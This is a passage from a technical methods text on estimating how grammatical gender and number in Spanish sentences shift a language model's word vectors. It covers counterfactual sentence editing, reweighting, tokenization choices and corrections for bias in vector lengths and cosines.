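A researcher can also correct for the imbalance without writing any new sentences. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, do this when they estimate how an attribute of a text affects its readers. Their method gives a text more weight if its attribute is unusual for a text of that kind. In the example, a nurse is masculine in 20% of sentences, so the masculine nurse sentence gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Each masculine programmer sentence gets 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. The feminine sentences get the mirror-image weights:

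- Masculine: [5 × (2, 0) + 4 × 1.25 × (1, 3)] ÷ 10 = (1.5, 1.5)
- Feminine: [4 × 1.25 × (0, 0) + 5 × (0, 3)] ÷ 10 = (0, 1.5)

The difference is (1.5, 0), which is exactly ψ.

The weights are easy to calculate here because each lemma appears five times and the context does not matter. Contexts rarely repeat in real text, so the researcher has to replace each one with a summary, such as a list of topics or a vector from another model. Lin and colleagues point out that a summary that leaves out too much reintroduces bias, while a very detailed one can make the attribute almost perfectly predictable, giving a few texts enormous weights.

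Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, showed the second danger in a simulation where the true effect was 0.5. The plain difference in means was too high by 0.11 on average. Weighting by a summary of the full text reduced the error only to 0.09, because the summary revealed the treatment in nearly every document. When they deleted the words that defined the treatment before weighting, the error fell below 0.01.

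The paired estimator avoids the problem because it needs no estimate of how likely each gender is. The network computes both vectors for every sentence, and the difficulty is instead in writing the second sentence correctly.

### Which population?

The expectation in ψ = E[Δ(ℓ, z)] is over a population of lemmas and contexts, which the researcher has to specify. If 90% of the sentences in the example were about nurses, ψ would be 0.9 × (2, 0) + 0.1 × (1, 0) = (1.9, 0). The average effect would be more than a quarter larger than before, even though the network and the individual effects had not changed.

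ψ is therefore not a property of the model alone. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about experiments that edit a model's internal activations. Such an experiment supports a claim about the average change over the prompts the researchers tested, and whether the result carries over to other prompts is a separate question.

Amini and colleagues took their sentences from Spanish treebanks, which are collections of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. The annotations make the sentences easier to rewrite because they show which words agree with the focus noun. But treebanks are small compared with the text that models are trained on, and their mix of topics reflects what their makers chose to annotate. An average over a treebank therefore describes the effect of gender in sentences like the ones it contains.

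Text from the web is closer to what many models learned from and includes more informal writing. *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, which used Wikipedia, acknowledges that more colloquial text, such as Reddit posts, might give different results. A researcher who uses web text usually needs a program to find the words that agree with each noun. If the program fails more often on long or badly punctuated sentences, and the researcher drops the sentences it fails on, the average no longer covers the original population.

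#### Templates

A template is a fixed sentence with a slot for the noun, such as "The text mentions the ___". It lets a researcher put every noun in the same contexts, and the counterfactual sentences are easy to write. Amini and colleagues describe using templates as a change of distribution. Templates give an unbiased average for a population of template sentences, but few people write such sentences.

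Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, compared templates with Wikipedia sentences for almost 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French. They used the unpaired difference because each of these nouns has only one gender and so can't be paired with a version in the other. They removed the resulting direction from the vectors of held-out nouns and measured how much of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns disappeared. They also measured how much of the gap between pairs like *actor* and *actriz* remained, since they wanted to preserve that gap.

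Templates removed slightly more of the gap between inanimate nouns than Wikipedia did in all six combinations of language and model. For BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, templates removed 98.0% of the gap and Wikipedia removed 96.6%. On the score that combines both goals, which Xiao and Li chose as their main measure, templates scored higher in three combinations and Wikipedia in the other three. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that templates isolate grammatical gender best.

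Templates remove the part of the selection term that comes from context, since masculine and feminine nouns now appear in the same contexts. The part that comes from the lemmas remains. For example, if more of the masculine nouns in the list are tools and more of the feminine ones are abstract ideas, that difference is still present when the nouns fill the same templates.

#### The model's own output

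The texts a model would generate can serve as the population to average over. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this population to measure how much information a model's vectors carry about an attribute. It calculates how often each combination of word, attribute value and vector occurs. Every generated text counts equally, so a word in a short text has more weight than a word in a long one. This population suits questions about how a model behaves as it writes, and using it means choosing how to sample from the model instead of choosing a corpus. It is less natural for BERT, which learned to fill in gaps rather than write whole texts.

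A model's output can also have strong correlations. Guerner and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only two verb forms, *goes* 70% of the time and *walk* 30% of the time. The lemma then determines the verb's number (singular or plural), so a part of the vector that recorded only the lemma would contain all 0.88 bits of information about number. An unpaired difference between singular and plural would subtract the vector for *walk* from the vector for *goes*, mixing the change of number with the change of verb. ψ would be undefined for this population because positivity fails for both verbs. Guerner and colleagues therefore construct an artificial distribution in which the part of the vector that encodes number varies independently of the rest.

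#### Sentences, lemmas and subgroups

After choosing a corpus, a researcher has to decide whether to average over sentences or lemmas. Averaging over sentences gives more weight to nouns that appear more often. Averaging over lemmas means finding the mean effect for each lemma and then averaging those means, so that every noun counts equally. In the original example, both methods give the same result because each noun has five sentences. In the version with 90% nurses, the average over sentences is (1.9, 0) and the average over lemmas is (1.5, 0).

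An average over sentences describes the effect on a noun that a reader is likely to come across. An average over lemmas better suits claims about the vocabulary, but it can depend heavily on rare nouns, whose means may come from only one or two sentences. Stańczak and colleagues gave common and rare nouns equal weight in their study of adjectives.

Xiao and Li also tried giving less weight to nouns whose vectors leaned towards male or female words. For BETO with Wikipedia sentences, this reduced the share of the gap they removed from 96.6% to 83.1% or less. It made almost no difference for XLM-R, a multilingual model, so the effect of the weighting depends on the model as well as on the nouns.

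A researcher can also report averages for subgroups, such as one lemma, one topic or the sentences that were originally masculine. Statisticians call these conditional average treatment effects, and Feldman and colleagues estimate them for texts with given characteristics. Readers interested in a different population can combine these averages in new proportions. Given the effects (2, 0) for nurses and (1, 0) for programmers, they can work out ψ for any mixture of the two. Lin and colleagues' weights make the same adjustment sentence by sentence. If nurses make up 50% of the corpus but 90% of the population, each nurse sentence gets a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 and each programmer sentence gets 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2.

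Reweighting by lemma works only if each lemma has the same average effect in both corpora. If "nurse" appears in hospital reports in one corpus and in film reviews in the other, its average effect may differ between them. No weighting can recover the effect for a lemma missing from the original corpus.

### When the paired estimator is unbiased

An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the quantity it estimates. For the paired estimator, this requires that the sentences come from the target population and that every counterfactual sentence be correct. Each sentence's Δ then has an expected value of ψ, and so does the mean of N of them.

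The corpus should match the target population's mix of masculine and feminine nouns, even if that mix is unequal. If 80% of the focus nouns in the population are masculine, then on average 80% of the sampled sentences should have a masculine focus noun, and ψ will give 80% of the weight to the contexts in which masculine nouns appear. The sentences do not need to be independent. Feldman and colleagues make the usual assumption of independent draws, but sentences from the same article tend to share a topic and a style. This dependence does not bias the estimate, but it makes the estimate less precise than one from the same number of independent sentences.

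Sampling from the wrong population causes a bias that more data will not remove. Suppose a researcher wants ψ for a corpus with 90% nurses but samples equal numbers of nurses and programmers. As the sample grows, the estimate will approach (1.5, 0), when the correct answer is (1.9, 0). Discarding sentences that are hard to rewrite causes the same problem, even if the original sample was representative.

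Incorrect counterfactuals add a bias equal to the share of sentences affected multiplied by the average error in their Δ. A native speaker checked 100 altered sentences and found 27 wrong. Suppose the same share of pairs in the example were wrong and the mistakes shifted Δ by (−0.5, 1) on average. The bias would be 0.27 × (−0.5, 1) = (−0.135, 0.27), and the estimate would tend towards (1.365, 0.27). Many mistakes may shift the vector much less, for example if the program fails to change a word far from the noun. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Estimating the bias therefore requires some measure of how much each kind of mistake changes the vector, as well as the share of incorrect sentences.

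### If gender affects the context

Line 2 of the derivation assumed that changing a noun's gender would not change the rest of the sentence, apart from agreement. This may not be true, because a writer might mention a female programmer's team where they would have mentioned a male programmer's deadline.

Suppose the programmer's vectors depend on the context as follows:

| Context | Masculine vector | Feminine vector | Effect Δ |
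|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Team | (1, 5) | (0, 5) | (1, 0) |

The effect is (1, 0) in both contexts, so the average of Δ is also (1, 0). Now suppose writers would mention the deadline three times out of four if the noun were masculine, and the team three times out of four if it were feminine. The average masculine vector would be (1, 3.5) and the average feminine vector (0, 4.5). The total effect of gender, which includes its effect on what writers mention, would be (1, −1).

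The paired estimator leaves out the −1 because it keeps the deadline in a sentence that originally had one. If gender affects the context, the average of Δ is the effect of gender with the context held fixed, not its total effect. The do-operator definition would then give (1, −1), and the two formulas for ψ would no longer be equal.

*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* defines an effect that holds the context fixed. It considers questions such as how an email's politeness affects the time until a reply, where part of the text may depend on both the politeness and other things. The effect keeps that part as it would be in a polite email and is averaged over the polite emails. The equivalent for gender is the average effect among masculine nouns, which was (1.2, 0) in the ten sentences. ψ instead uses the contexts of all the sentences, including those that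 writers composed around feminine nouns.

Whether the derivation's assumption is reasonable depends partly on what "gender" means. In Amini and colleagues' graph, it is a grammatical feature. If a writer mentions the team because they have a particular woman in mind, the connection between gender and that mention runs through the meaning and is a backdoor path, which the derivation correctly removes. The assumption fails only if the grammatical feature itself affects the writer's choice of other words.

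There is little sign of this for inanimate nouns, since Stańczak and colleagues found that the link between gender and adjectives almost vanished once they adjusted for meaning. However, they did not test animate nouns, the kind for which Amini and colleagues measure the effect of gender. The grammatical gender of a noun for a person usually matches the person's gender, so text alone can hardly show which of the two influenced the writer. If "gender" means that the sentence is about a man or a woman, the causal graph needs an arrow from gender to context, and the average of Δ should be read as a fixed-context effect.

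Neubrander and colleagues distinguish the same two questions for human readers. The first is how a reader's response changes when an attribute changes and the rest of the text stays the same. The second is how responses differ between documents with the attribute and documents without it, including the effects of everything else that tends to differ between them. A researcher can answer the second question by giving people randomly chosen documents of each kind and comparing the average responses. Lin and colleagues call the result the natural causal effect. Their example is humour in film scripts, where funny scripts also tend to be more optimistic.

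If the reader is a network, the unpaired difference is the answer to this second question. The value (1.2, 1.8) correctly describes how the vectors differ between sentences with masculine nouns and sentences with feminine ones in that corpus, which helps predict what the network will compute on similar text. But most of this difference comes from a change of profession, and therefore of lemma, so it is not the effect of gender on a noun. It is also not the total effect of (1, −1) in the programmer example, because there the lemma stays the same and only the context that writers choose for it changes. Measuring such an effect would require new sentences from writers randomly assigned to write about a male or a female programmer.

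## Writing the counterfactual sentences

The paired estimator needs a second version of every sentence in the corpus. Amini and colleagues produced these versions with a program that changes the focus noun and then the words that agree with it. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) had already developed this approach in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*. They wanted to add sentences to a language model's training data so that female engineers, for example, would appear there as often as male ones.

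Their method has four steps: analyse the grammar of the sentence, change the gender of one noun, work out which other words must change, and put those words into their new forms. For the third step, they trained a statistical model on treebanks. The model scores how well the genders of two linked words fit together, given their parts of speech and the type of link, and a separate setting discourages unnecessary changes. Amini and colleagues instead used hand-written rules for this step.

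### The algorithm on one sentence

In the dependency tree of *El programador talentoso escribió el código*, the verb *escribió* is at the top. *Programador* depends on it as its subject and *código* as its object, and the articles and the adjective are below their nouns. The program starts at the top and follows each branch to its end before starting the next.

| Step | Word | What the program does | Gender edit | Number edit |
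|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *escribió* | Moves on, because this is not a noun | | |
| 2 | *programador* | Makes it the focus noun and changes it | *programadora* | *programadores* |
| 3 | *escribió* | Changes the verb, because the focus noun is its subject | *escribió* | *escribieron* |
| 4 | *el* | Changes the focus noun's article | *la* | *los* |
| 5 | *talentoso* | Changes the focus noun's adjective | *talentosa* | *talentosos* |
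| 6 | *el código* | Leaves it alone, because it is not below the focus noun | *el código* | *el código* |

The gender edit leaves the verb unchanged because Spanish verbs like *escribió* do not mark gender. After processing a word, the procedure runs recursively on each word below it, with a label that records whether the focus noun is directly above, further up or not yet found.

Each focus noun gets its own copy of the sentence. When the attribute is gender, *código* gets no copy because it is inanimate. When the attribute is number, its copy is *El programador talentoso escribió los códigos*.

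Another rule covers the copula, a linking verb such as *es* (is). In *El hombre es un programador* (The man is a programmer), *programador* is at the top of the tree, with *hombre* and *es* below it. The program changes *programador*, its article, its subject and the subject's article, which gives *La mujer es una programadora*. In the number edit, *es* also becomes *son*. The last rule changes an adjective that depends on another adjective, presumably for phrases like *joven y talentoso* (young and talented). The full program also handles contractions, changing *al programador* (to the programmer) to *a la programadora*.

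### Words the rules miss

The pseudocode that Amini and colleagues published is simplified and omits the functions that produce the new word forms, so the full program may handle cases that the pseudocode doesn't. As printed, it has no step for pronouns that refer back to the noun. *El programador dijo que él escribió el código* (The programmer said that he wrote the code) would become *La programadora dijo que él escribió el código*, which is grammatical, but *él* (he) now refers to someone other than the programmer.

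The rules also have no step for verbs in relative clauses, which matters when changing a noun's number. In *El programador que escribió el código llegó tarde* (The programmer who wrote the code arrived late), they would make *programador* and *llegó* plural but leave *escribió* singular.

The rules have a less obvious gap for adjectives after a copula. In *El ingeniero es experto* (The engineer is skilled), *experto* is at the top of the tree. The rule for subjects applies the verb function to the word above the noun, which here is an adjective. Unless that function also changes adjectives, the result is the ungrammatical *La ingeniera es experto*.

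Zmigrod and colleagues' method had trouble with nouns joined by "and". When *ingeniero* becomes feminine in *él es un ingeniero y escritor* (he is an engineer and a writer), their model may leave *escritor* masculine, because joined nouns do not normally need the same gender and the model has no information that both words describe one person. Adding that information would have created loops in the network of linked words and made the calculation inexact. For the same reason, the method failed to convert nouns that modify other nouns or serve as indirect objects.

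They measured how often this happens on 136 Spanish sentences that native speakers had edited by hand. Simple rules linking only articles and adjectives to nouns found 51% of the words that needed a new gender, and 97% of the changes they made were right. The trained model found 74% of them, and 93% of its changes were right. Both methods missed necessary changes much more often than they made unnecessary ones. Amini and colleagues' rules also cover subjects and copulas, so they should miss fewer changes than the simple rules did.

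### The treebank sentences

Amini and colleagues used two treebanks, AnCora and GSD, and identified the animate nouns with Open Multilingual WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. The table shows how many focus nouns had each value.

| Treebank | Masculine | Feminine | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnCora, training and development data | 1,029 | 203 | 14,602 | 6,692 |
| AnCora, test data | 107 | 21 | 1,540 | 693 |
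| GSD, training and development data | 403 | 135 | 9,141 | 3,993 |

The gender data has far fewer nouns than the number data because only animate nouns count. In the AnCora training and development data, 84% of these nouns are masculine, so most gender edits change masculine to feminine. The masculine vectors therefore come mostly from sentences people wrote, and the feminine vectors mostly from sentences the program generated. Amini and colleagues made a balanced version of the data and saw similar results.

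A noun can also be animate in one sentence and inanimate in another. Zmigrod and colleagues, who also used WordNet, give the example of *alemán*, which can mean a German man or the German language. A program that treats *alemán* as animate would turn *El alemán es difícil* (German is difficult) into *La alemana es difícil* (The German woman is difficult).

Under the printed rules, a focus noun can't be below another noun in the syntax tree. In *la hija del programador* (the programmer's daughter), the rules can change *hija* but not *programador*. If the full program works the same way, the average leaves out nouns in this position.

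A native speaker checked 100 edited sentences, with equal numbers for each treebank, attribute and attribute value. The speaker judged 73% of them correct (95% confidence interval 64% to 82%). The rate was 76% for gender and 70% for number. With 50 sentences for each attribute, this is a difference of only three sentences, so it is not good evidence that number is harder to edit.

The speaker judged grammaticality, so the sentence about the German woman would pass, as would the one in which "he" is somebody else. The share of edits that change only the intended attribute could therefore be lower than 73%.

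### How faulty edits bias the average

Suppose each vector has two numbers. A correct change of gender adds 2 to the first. The second is 0 in a grammatical sentence and 1 in one where an adjective disagrees with its noun. The true average effect is then (2, 0).

Now suppose the program fails to change an adjective in 24% of the 1,232 gender pairs from AnCora, and that this reduces the effect on the first number to 1.5. The average for the first number becomes:

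0.76 × 2 + 0.24 × 1.5 = 1.88

For the second number, the direction of the edit matters. About 247 of the faulty sentences are feminine versions of masculine originals. The feminine vector is subtracted, so each contributes −1. The other 49 are masculine versions of feminine originals, and each contributes +1. The average is:

(49 − 247) ÷ 1,232 = −0.16

The paired estimator therefore gives (1.88, −0.16) instead of (2, 0). With equal numbers of masculine and feminine originals, the error in the second number would cancel out, but the error in the first would remain because a missed adjective weakens the contrast whether the original is masculine or feminine.

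A native speaker could help remove this bias by repairing a random sample of the edited sentences instead of only marking them right or wrong. The researcher would calculate Δ before and after each repair, average the change over the whole sample (counting zero for sentences that needed no repair), and add that average to the estimate. In this example, the expected correction is (0.12, 0.16).

### English number and Spanish gender

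In English, changing a noun's number changes few other words, because *the*, most adjectives, and past-tense verbs other than *was* have the same form in the singular and plural. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used pairs such as *The parent near the cars* and *The parents near the cars*, which differ by one letter and which a model should continue with *was* and *were* respectively.

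Changing a noun's number in English causes other complications. When *a programmer* becomes *programmers*, the edit removes a word and shifts the position of everything after it. The edit can also change a pronoun and remove information about gender. When *The programmer finished her code* becomes *The programmers finished their code*, the sentence no longer shows that the programmer is a woman, so the difference between the vectors may reflect the lost gender information as well as the change in number.

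Changing the gender in a Spanish sentence usually leaves the number of words unchanged, and pronouns are less of a problem because speakers often omit them and *su* means both "his" and "her". But gender shows in articles, adjectives, participles and some pronouns, and the program has to find all of them. If it changes only the noun, a model trained on the resulting sentences can come to favor ungrammatical phrases. Zmigrod and colleagues trained a model on Spanish text to which they had added copies with only the gendered nouns swapped. The model gave the ungrammatical *El ingeniera bueno* about twice the probability of *El ingeniero bueno* (the good engineer), while a model trained on the original text gave the ungrammatical phrase about a hundredth of the probability of the correct one.

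Grammatical agreement can also reveal the answer. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) studies which jobs models associate with men and women. After *Ella es* (She is), a model could choose the feminine *ingeniera* (engineer) over the masculine *ingeniero* because of the grammar alone. The study therefore leaves both the subject and the job blank and offers two pairs, *Él* with *ingeniero* and *Ella* with *ingeniera*.

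English expresses gender mostly through vocabulary. *GKnow* (2026) makes English pairs by replacing a word with its counterpart from a list, such as *waiter* with *waitress*. The list also includes *bachelor* and *spinster*, and *wizard* and *witch*, which differ in connotation as well as gender. *Programmer* has no counterpart, so a researcher would have to add a word like *female*.

### Templates

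Templates make it easier to edit sentences correctly, because someone can check each sentence frame once and reuse it with many nouns. Amini and colleagues built theirs from Winogender and WinoBias, two English datasets that test for gender bias in how systems interpret pronouns. In one sentence, a developer cannot communicate with a writer because "he only understands the code", and the system has to work out that "he" is the developer.

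Machine translation into Spanish tends to give professions their stereotypical gender and ignore the pronoun. To prevent this, Amini and colleagues put *handsome* or *pretty* before the noun. They also made one copy with a male writer and another with a female writer, so that the writer's gender would stay the same when the developer's changed. After translating the sentences with Google Translate and dropping those with the wrong gender, they had 2,740 pairs.

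These pairs change the pronoun along with the noun, while the printed rules for treebank sentences do not change the pronoun. But Amini and colleagues do not describe a step that removes the added adjectives. If *handsome* and *pretty* stayed in the sentences and were translated into different Spanish adjectives, each pair would differ in vocabulary as well as gender.

Adding a word that names someone's group can distort a measurement in other ways. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, filled templates with racial labels and had models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. On one of their three template sets, most of the models they fine-tuned misclassified positive and neutral sentences about White people as negative more often than average. The other two sets showed similar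 but less consistent patterns.

Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this reflects a real bias against White people. They suspect the cause is markedness, the habit of mentioning a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default. American texts often say "president" for a White president and "Black president" for a Black one, so "White president" is an unusual phrase. Testing this explanation properly would probably require training a model from scratch on text that labels every group consistently, and they have not done this. In the meantime, they suggest comparing labelled and unlabelled versions of the same text, such as "a White CEO" and "a CEO".

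The problem should be smaller for *programador* and *programadora* than for an English phrase like *male nurse*, because a Spanish noun has to have a gender and neither form needs an extra label.

Template results may also depend on the lack of surrounding text. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), models filled a blank in Winogender-style sentences with a masculine or feminine pronoun, and adding context changed the probabilities in every model. However, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models*, found that synthetic data reliably reproduced the bias patterns in natural text. Their study was about how models treat named entities, so it does not show that templates give the right vector for grammatical gender.

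Templates are the best choice when a researcher wants to vary one word at a time, or when a language has no treebank. They are poorly suited to estimating an average effect over ordinary text, because template sentences come from a different population.

### Hand-written pairs

People who know the language can handle pronouns, joined nouns and ambiguous words that a program gets wrong, but editing by hand takes time. The Spanish and Hebrew sentences that Zmigrod and colleagues had native speakers edit averaged 37 words.

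A small set may still be enough. If a number in Δ varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 1, its average over 40 independent, correctly edited sentences has a standard error of 1 ÷ √40, or about 0.16. That is as large as the bias in the second number from all 1,232 program-edited pairs in the example. Hand editing is therefore better when the average only needs to be roughly right, or when the question concerns a few difficult constructions. For small effects or many subgroups, it is better to have a program write the sentences and people repair a sample.

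### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can rewrite a sentence without using a dependency tree, and it may detect that *alemán* means a language or that "he" refers to the programmer. It can also make unrequested changes.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three models write counterfactuals in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. The models had to find the words that most influenced a classifier's decision, replace them, and so move the text into a different category, such as from travel to health. Wang and colleagues found four common types of error:

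- The model returned the original text unchanged. This happened in 6.7% of cases on average for topic classification and 2.1% for a task about whether one sentence follows from another.
- It added a word like "not", which often failed to change the category.
- It wrote a text that contradicted itself.
- It answered in the wrong language. This was rare in English, German and Spanish but frequent in lower-resource languages such as Arabic and Swahili.

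They also tried writing the counterfactuals in English and translating them. In most cases the translations changed the classifier's decision more often, but they were on average 15% less similar to the original texts, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to change only one attribute.

These error rates do not carry over directly to gender edits, because changing the gender of *programador* requires only grammatical changes, not new content as a change of topic does. The three models were also fairly small (7 to 70 billion parameters), and the best current models are much more capable. The same types of error are still worth checking for, since the classifiers Wang and colleagues trained on the data improved overall when they removed the unchanged texts and those in the wrong language.

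Unwanted changes can be hard to notice in fluent text. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompts in which other wording varied along with race and gender. In a scenario about a 60-year-old military recruit, the white woman was "elderly", the white man "old" and the white non-binary person "young". Some pronouns had typos, such as "hwer" for "her". The researchers therefore used templates.

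A language model is most useful for rewriting sentences with pronouns, relative clauses or ambiguous nouns, and text without reliable grammatical annotations. The researcher should specify the noun and its new value in the instruction, and allow no other changes except those needed for agreement. A program can then list every word that differs between the two versions so that a person can check them. Editing the vector directly would avoid rewriting the text, but the researcher would first need to know how the model being studied represents gender.

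### Checking an edited sentence

The following checklist is for Spanish edits of gender or number. If the answer to any question is no, the researcher should repair the sentence. If that is impossible, the researcher should reject the pair and record the reason, because rejections change the population that the average describes.

1. Does the focus noun have both forms with the same basic meaning? For gender, does it refer to a person in this sentence? *Alemán* fails if it means the language.
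2. Does the rest of the sentence allow both values? A name like *Ana* can rule out a masculine noun, and *dos* rules out a singular one.
3. Did the focus noun change only in the intended attribute? *Programadoras* is the wrong counterpart for *programador* because it changes both gender and number.
4. Did every word that agrees with the noun change? The easiest ones to miss are adjectives after *es*, participles, joined nouns that describe the same person and, for number, verbs in relative clauses.
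5. Do all the pronouns still refer to the same people?
6. Does agreement explain every other difference between the two versions?
7. Would a native speaker accept the grammar? The sentence about the man who gave birth to six babies passes, but the researcher should flag it as implausible so that it is possible to calculate the average with and without such pairs.

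## Computing the average and checking its stability

Given a set of correct sentence pairs, a researcher can compute the average effect of gender with a short program:

1. Choose a model, fix its weights and switch off any random element.
2. Choose a layer.
3. Choose the word whose vector to record, usually the focus noun.
4. Decide which vector to use when the model splits that word into several pieces.
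5. Run both versions of each sentence through the model, one at a time.
6. Subtract the feminine vector from the masculine one.
7. Average the differences over all the sentences.
8. Report the length and direction of the average, with a measure of the sampling error in each.

The choice of layer affects what the result includes. BERT starts with a stored vector for each piece of text, adjusts it for position, and then applies 12 layers. Before the first layer, Δ for *programador* is mostly the difference between the stored vectors of the two forms, so it hardly varies between sentences. Later layers add information from the article, the adjective and the rest of the sentence.

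A length is hard to interpret by itself because vectors have different scales in different models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found numbers as large as 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. One solution is to divide the length by the typical distance between two nouns' vectors at the same layer. Xiao and Li rescaled every vector to a length of 1 before averaging, so the lengths of their averages can't be compared with lengths computed from unscaled vectors.

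### Nouns split into several pieces

Before a model processes a sentence, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into several subwords, each with its own vector. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, found that multilingual BERT's tokenizer split 14% of English words, 22% of French words and 67% of Finnish words.

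Suppose a tokenizer splits *programador* into *program* and *ador*, and *programadora* into *program* and *adora*. In GPT-2, the vector for *program* cannot reflect the ending that follows it, so an effect measured there would come entirely from the article. The vector for the last subword reflects both the article and the ending.

Ács and colleagues trained probes to predict a word's grammatical features from the vectors of its different subwords. With XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, the probes predicted a German noun's gender correctly 61% of the time from the first subword and 84% from the last. With multilingual BERT, the accuracies for Finnish noun case were 33% and 91%. Probes using the last subword were more accurate for every feature except Arabic case, though their advantage shrank in the higher layers.

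Averaging the subwords' vectors is another option. In *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), probes on the model mT5 reached 82.6% with the last subword and 75.3% with the average. Averaging can also shrink the effect. If gender changes the last subword's vector by (2, 0) and the first one's by (0.4, 0), the average changes by only (1.2, 0).

Amini and colleagues do not state which subword they used, so anyone repeating their estimate has to choose one. The last subword is the best default for Spanish, which marks gender and number at the end of the noun. The two forms may also split differently. For example, if *ingeniero* is a single token but *ingeniera* becomes *ingenier* and *a*, the subtraction compares a whole word with a one-letter ending. A researcher can check how much this matters by computing a separate average for nouns whose two forms have the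 same number of tokens.

### Why the average comes out too long

Sampling error makes an estimated vector longer. If the true average effect is zero, an estimate from a limited sample will differ from zero a little in each of its 768 numbers. The length depends on the squares of those numbers, so positive and negative errors both add to it.

Let ψ̂ be the average over N independent sentence pairs, and let V be the total variance of Δ, which is the sum of the variances of its 768 numbers. In each dimension, the expected square of the average is the square of the true value plus that dimension's variance divided by N. Adding up the dimensions gives:

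E[‖ψ̂‖²] = ‖ψ‖² + V/N

Suppose each number in Δ has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that V = 768 × 0.25 = 192. With 100 pairs, V/N is 1.92, and an attribute with no average effect would appear to have an effect of length 1.4. That length would be about 0.39 with the 1,232 gender pairs from AnCora's training and development data, and about 0.09 with the 21,294 number pairs. Comparing the lengths of the measured gender and number effects directly would therefore exaggerate the effect of gender relative to that of number.

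To remove the excess, the researcher splits the pairs at random into two halves, averages each half, and takes the dot product of the two averages (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries). The errors in the two averages are independent, so the dot product of the errors is zero on average, and the expected dot product of the averages is exactly ‖ψ‖².

Take four pairs with effects a = (2, 1), b = (1, −1), c = (2, −1) and d = (1, 1). Their average is (1.5, 0), which has a squared length of 2.25. They can be split into halves in three ways:

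| Split | Average of first half | Average of second half | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c, d | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 2.25 |
| a, c and b, d | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| a, d and b, c | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, −1) | 1.25 |

The mean of the dot products is 1.83, so the corrected length is about 1.35 instead of 1.5. A single split gives a noisy answer, and it is better to average over many. With independent pairs there is also a shortcut that gives the average over every possible split, where m is the mean squared length of the individual effects:

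(N × ‖ψ̂‖² − m) ÷ (N − 1)

In the example, the corrected value is (4 × 2.25 − 3.5) ÷ 3 = 1.83. It can be negative when the true effect is small. A negative value means the sample is too small to distinguish the effect from zero.

### Sentences that share a lemma

The formulas assume that the pairs are independent, but a corpus may contain *presidente* forty times. If gender has an unusually large effect on the vector for that noun, it probably does so in most of the forty sentences, so these sentences provide much less information than forty different nouns would.

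Suppose the 1,232 gender pairs contain 100 lemmas with about twelve sentences each, and half of the total variance of 192 is between lemmas. The between-lemma part shrinks only as the number of lemmas grows, so the expected excess in the squared length is 96/100 + 96/1,232, or about 1.04. The formula for independent pairs gives 0.16. Adding sentences for the same 100 lemmas reduces only the second term, so the excess stays above 0.96.

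The two halves should therefore contain different lemmas. If *presidente* appears in both, its peculiarities push both averages in the same direction, so they no longer cancel out in the dot product.

Resampling by lemma shows how uncertain the average is. The researcher draws 100 lemmas at random, with replacement, from the 100 in the data, and averages over all the sentences of the drawn lemmas to get a new estimate. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of the estimates shows how much the result depends on which nouns happened to be in the corpus. For the corrected length, the researcher has to split the lemmas into halves first and resample within each half, because otherwise copies of the same lemma could end up in both halves.

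This method treats the lemmas as a sample from a larger vocabulary. A researcher who cares only about these 100 nouns can keep them all and resample the sentences within each one, which usually gives a smaller margin of error.

### Comparing directions

Sampling error also makes the cosine between two estimates too low. Suppose two corpora have the same average effect, with a squared length of 4, and the error adds 1 to the squared length of each estimate. The expected dot product is still 4 if the corpora are independent, so the cosine will be about 4 ÷ (√5 × √5) = 0.8, although the true cosine is 1. Dividing by the corrected lengths gives 4 ÷ (2 × 2) = 1.

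When both estimates come from the same sentences, their errors may be correlated, which can raise the cosine instead. Computing one estimate from the first half of the lemmas and the other from the second half avoids this problem.

A cosine can also depend almost entirely on a few of the 768 dimensions. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributed to the cosines between random pairs of words in English Wikipedia. In the eleventh layer of BERT, a single dimension contributed 88% of the average cosine. When they removed it, the cosines in the remaining dimensions explained less than 5% of the variance in the original cosines.

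A rogue dimension has both a mean far from zero and an unusually large variance. Subtracting one vector from another cancels the mean, but the variance can still inflate the cosine similarity between differences. For example, the differences (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99 because of their first number. If that number has a standard deviation of 20 across the corpus and the other two have standard deviations of 1, dividing each number by its standard deviation gives (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.2.

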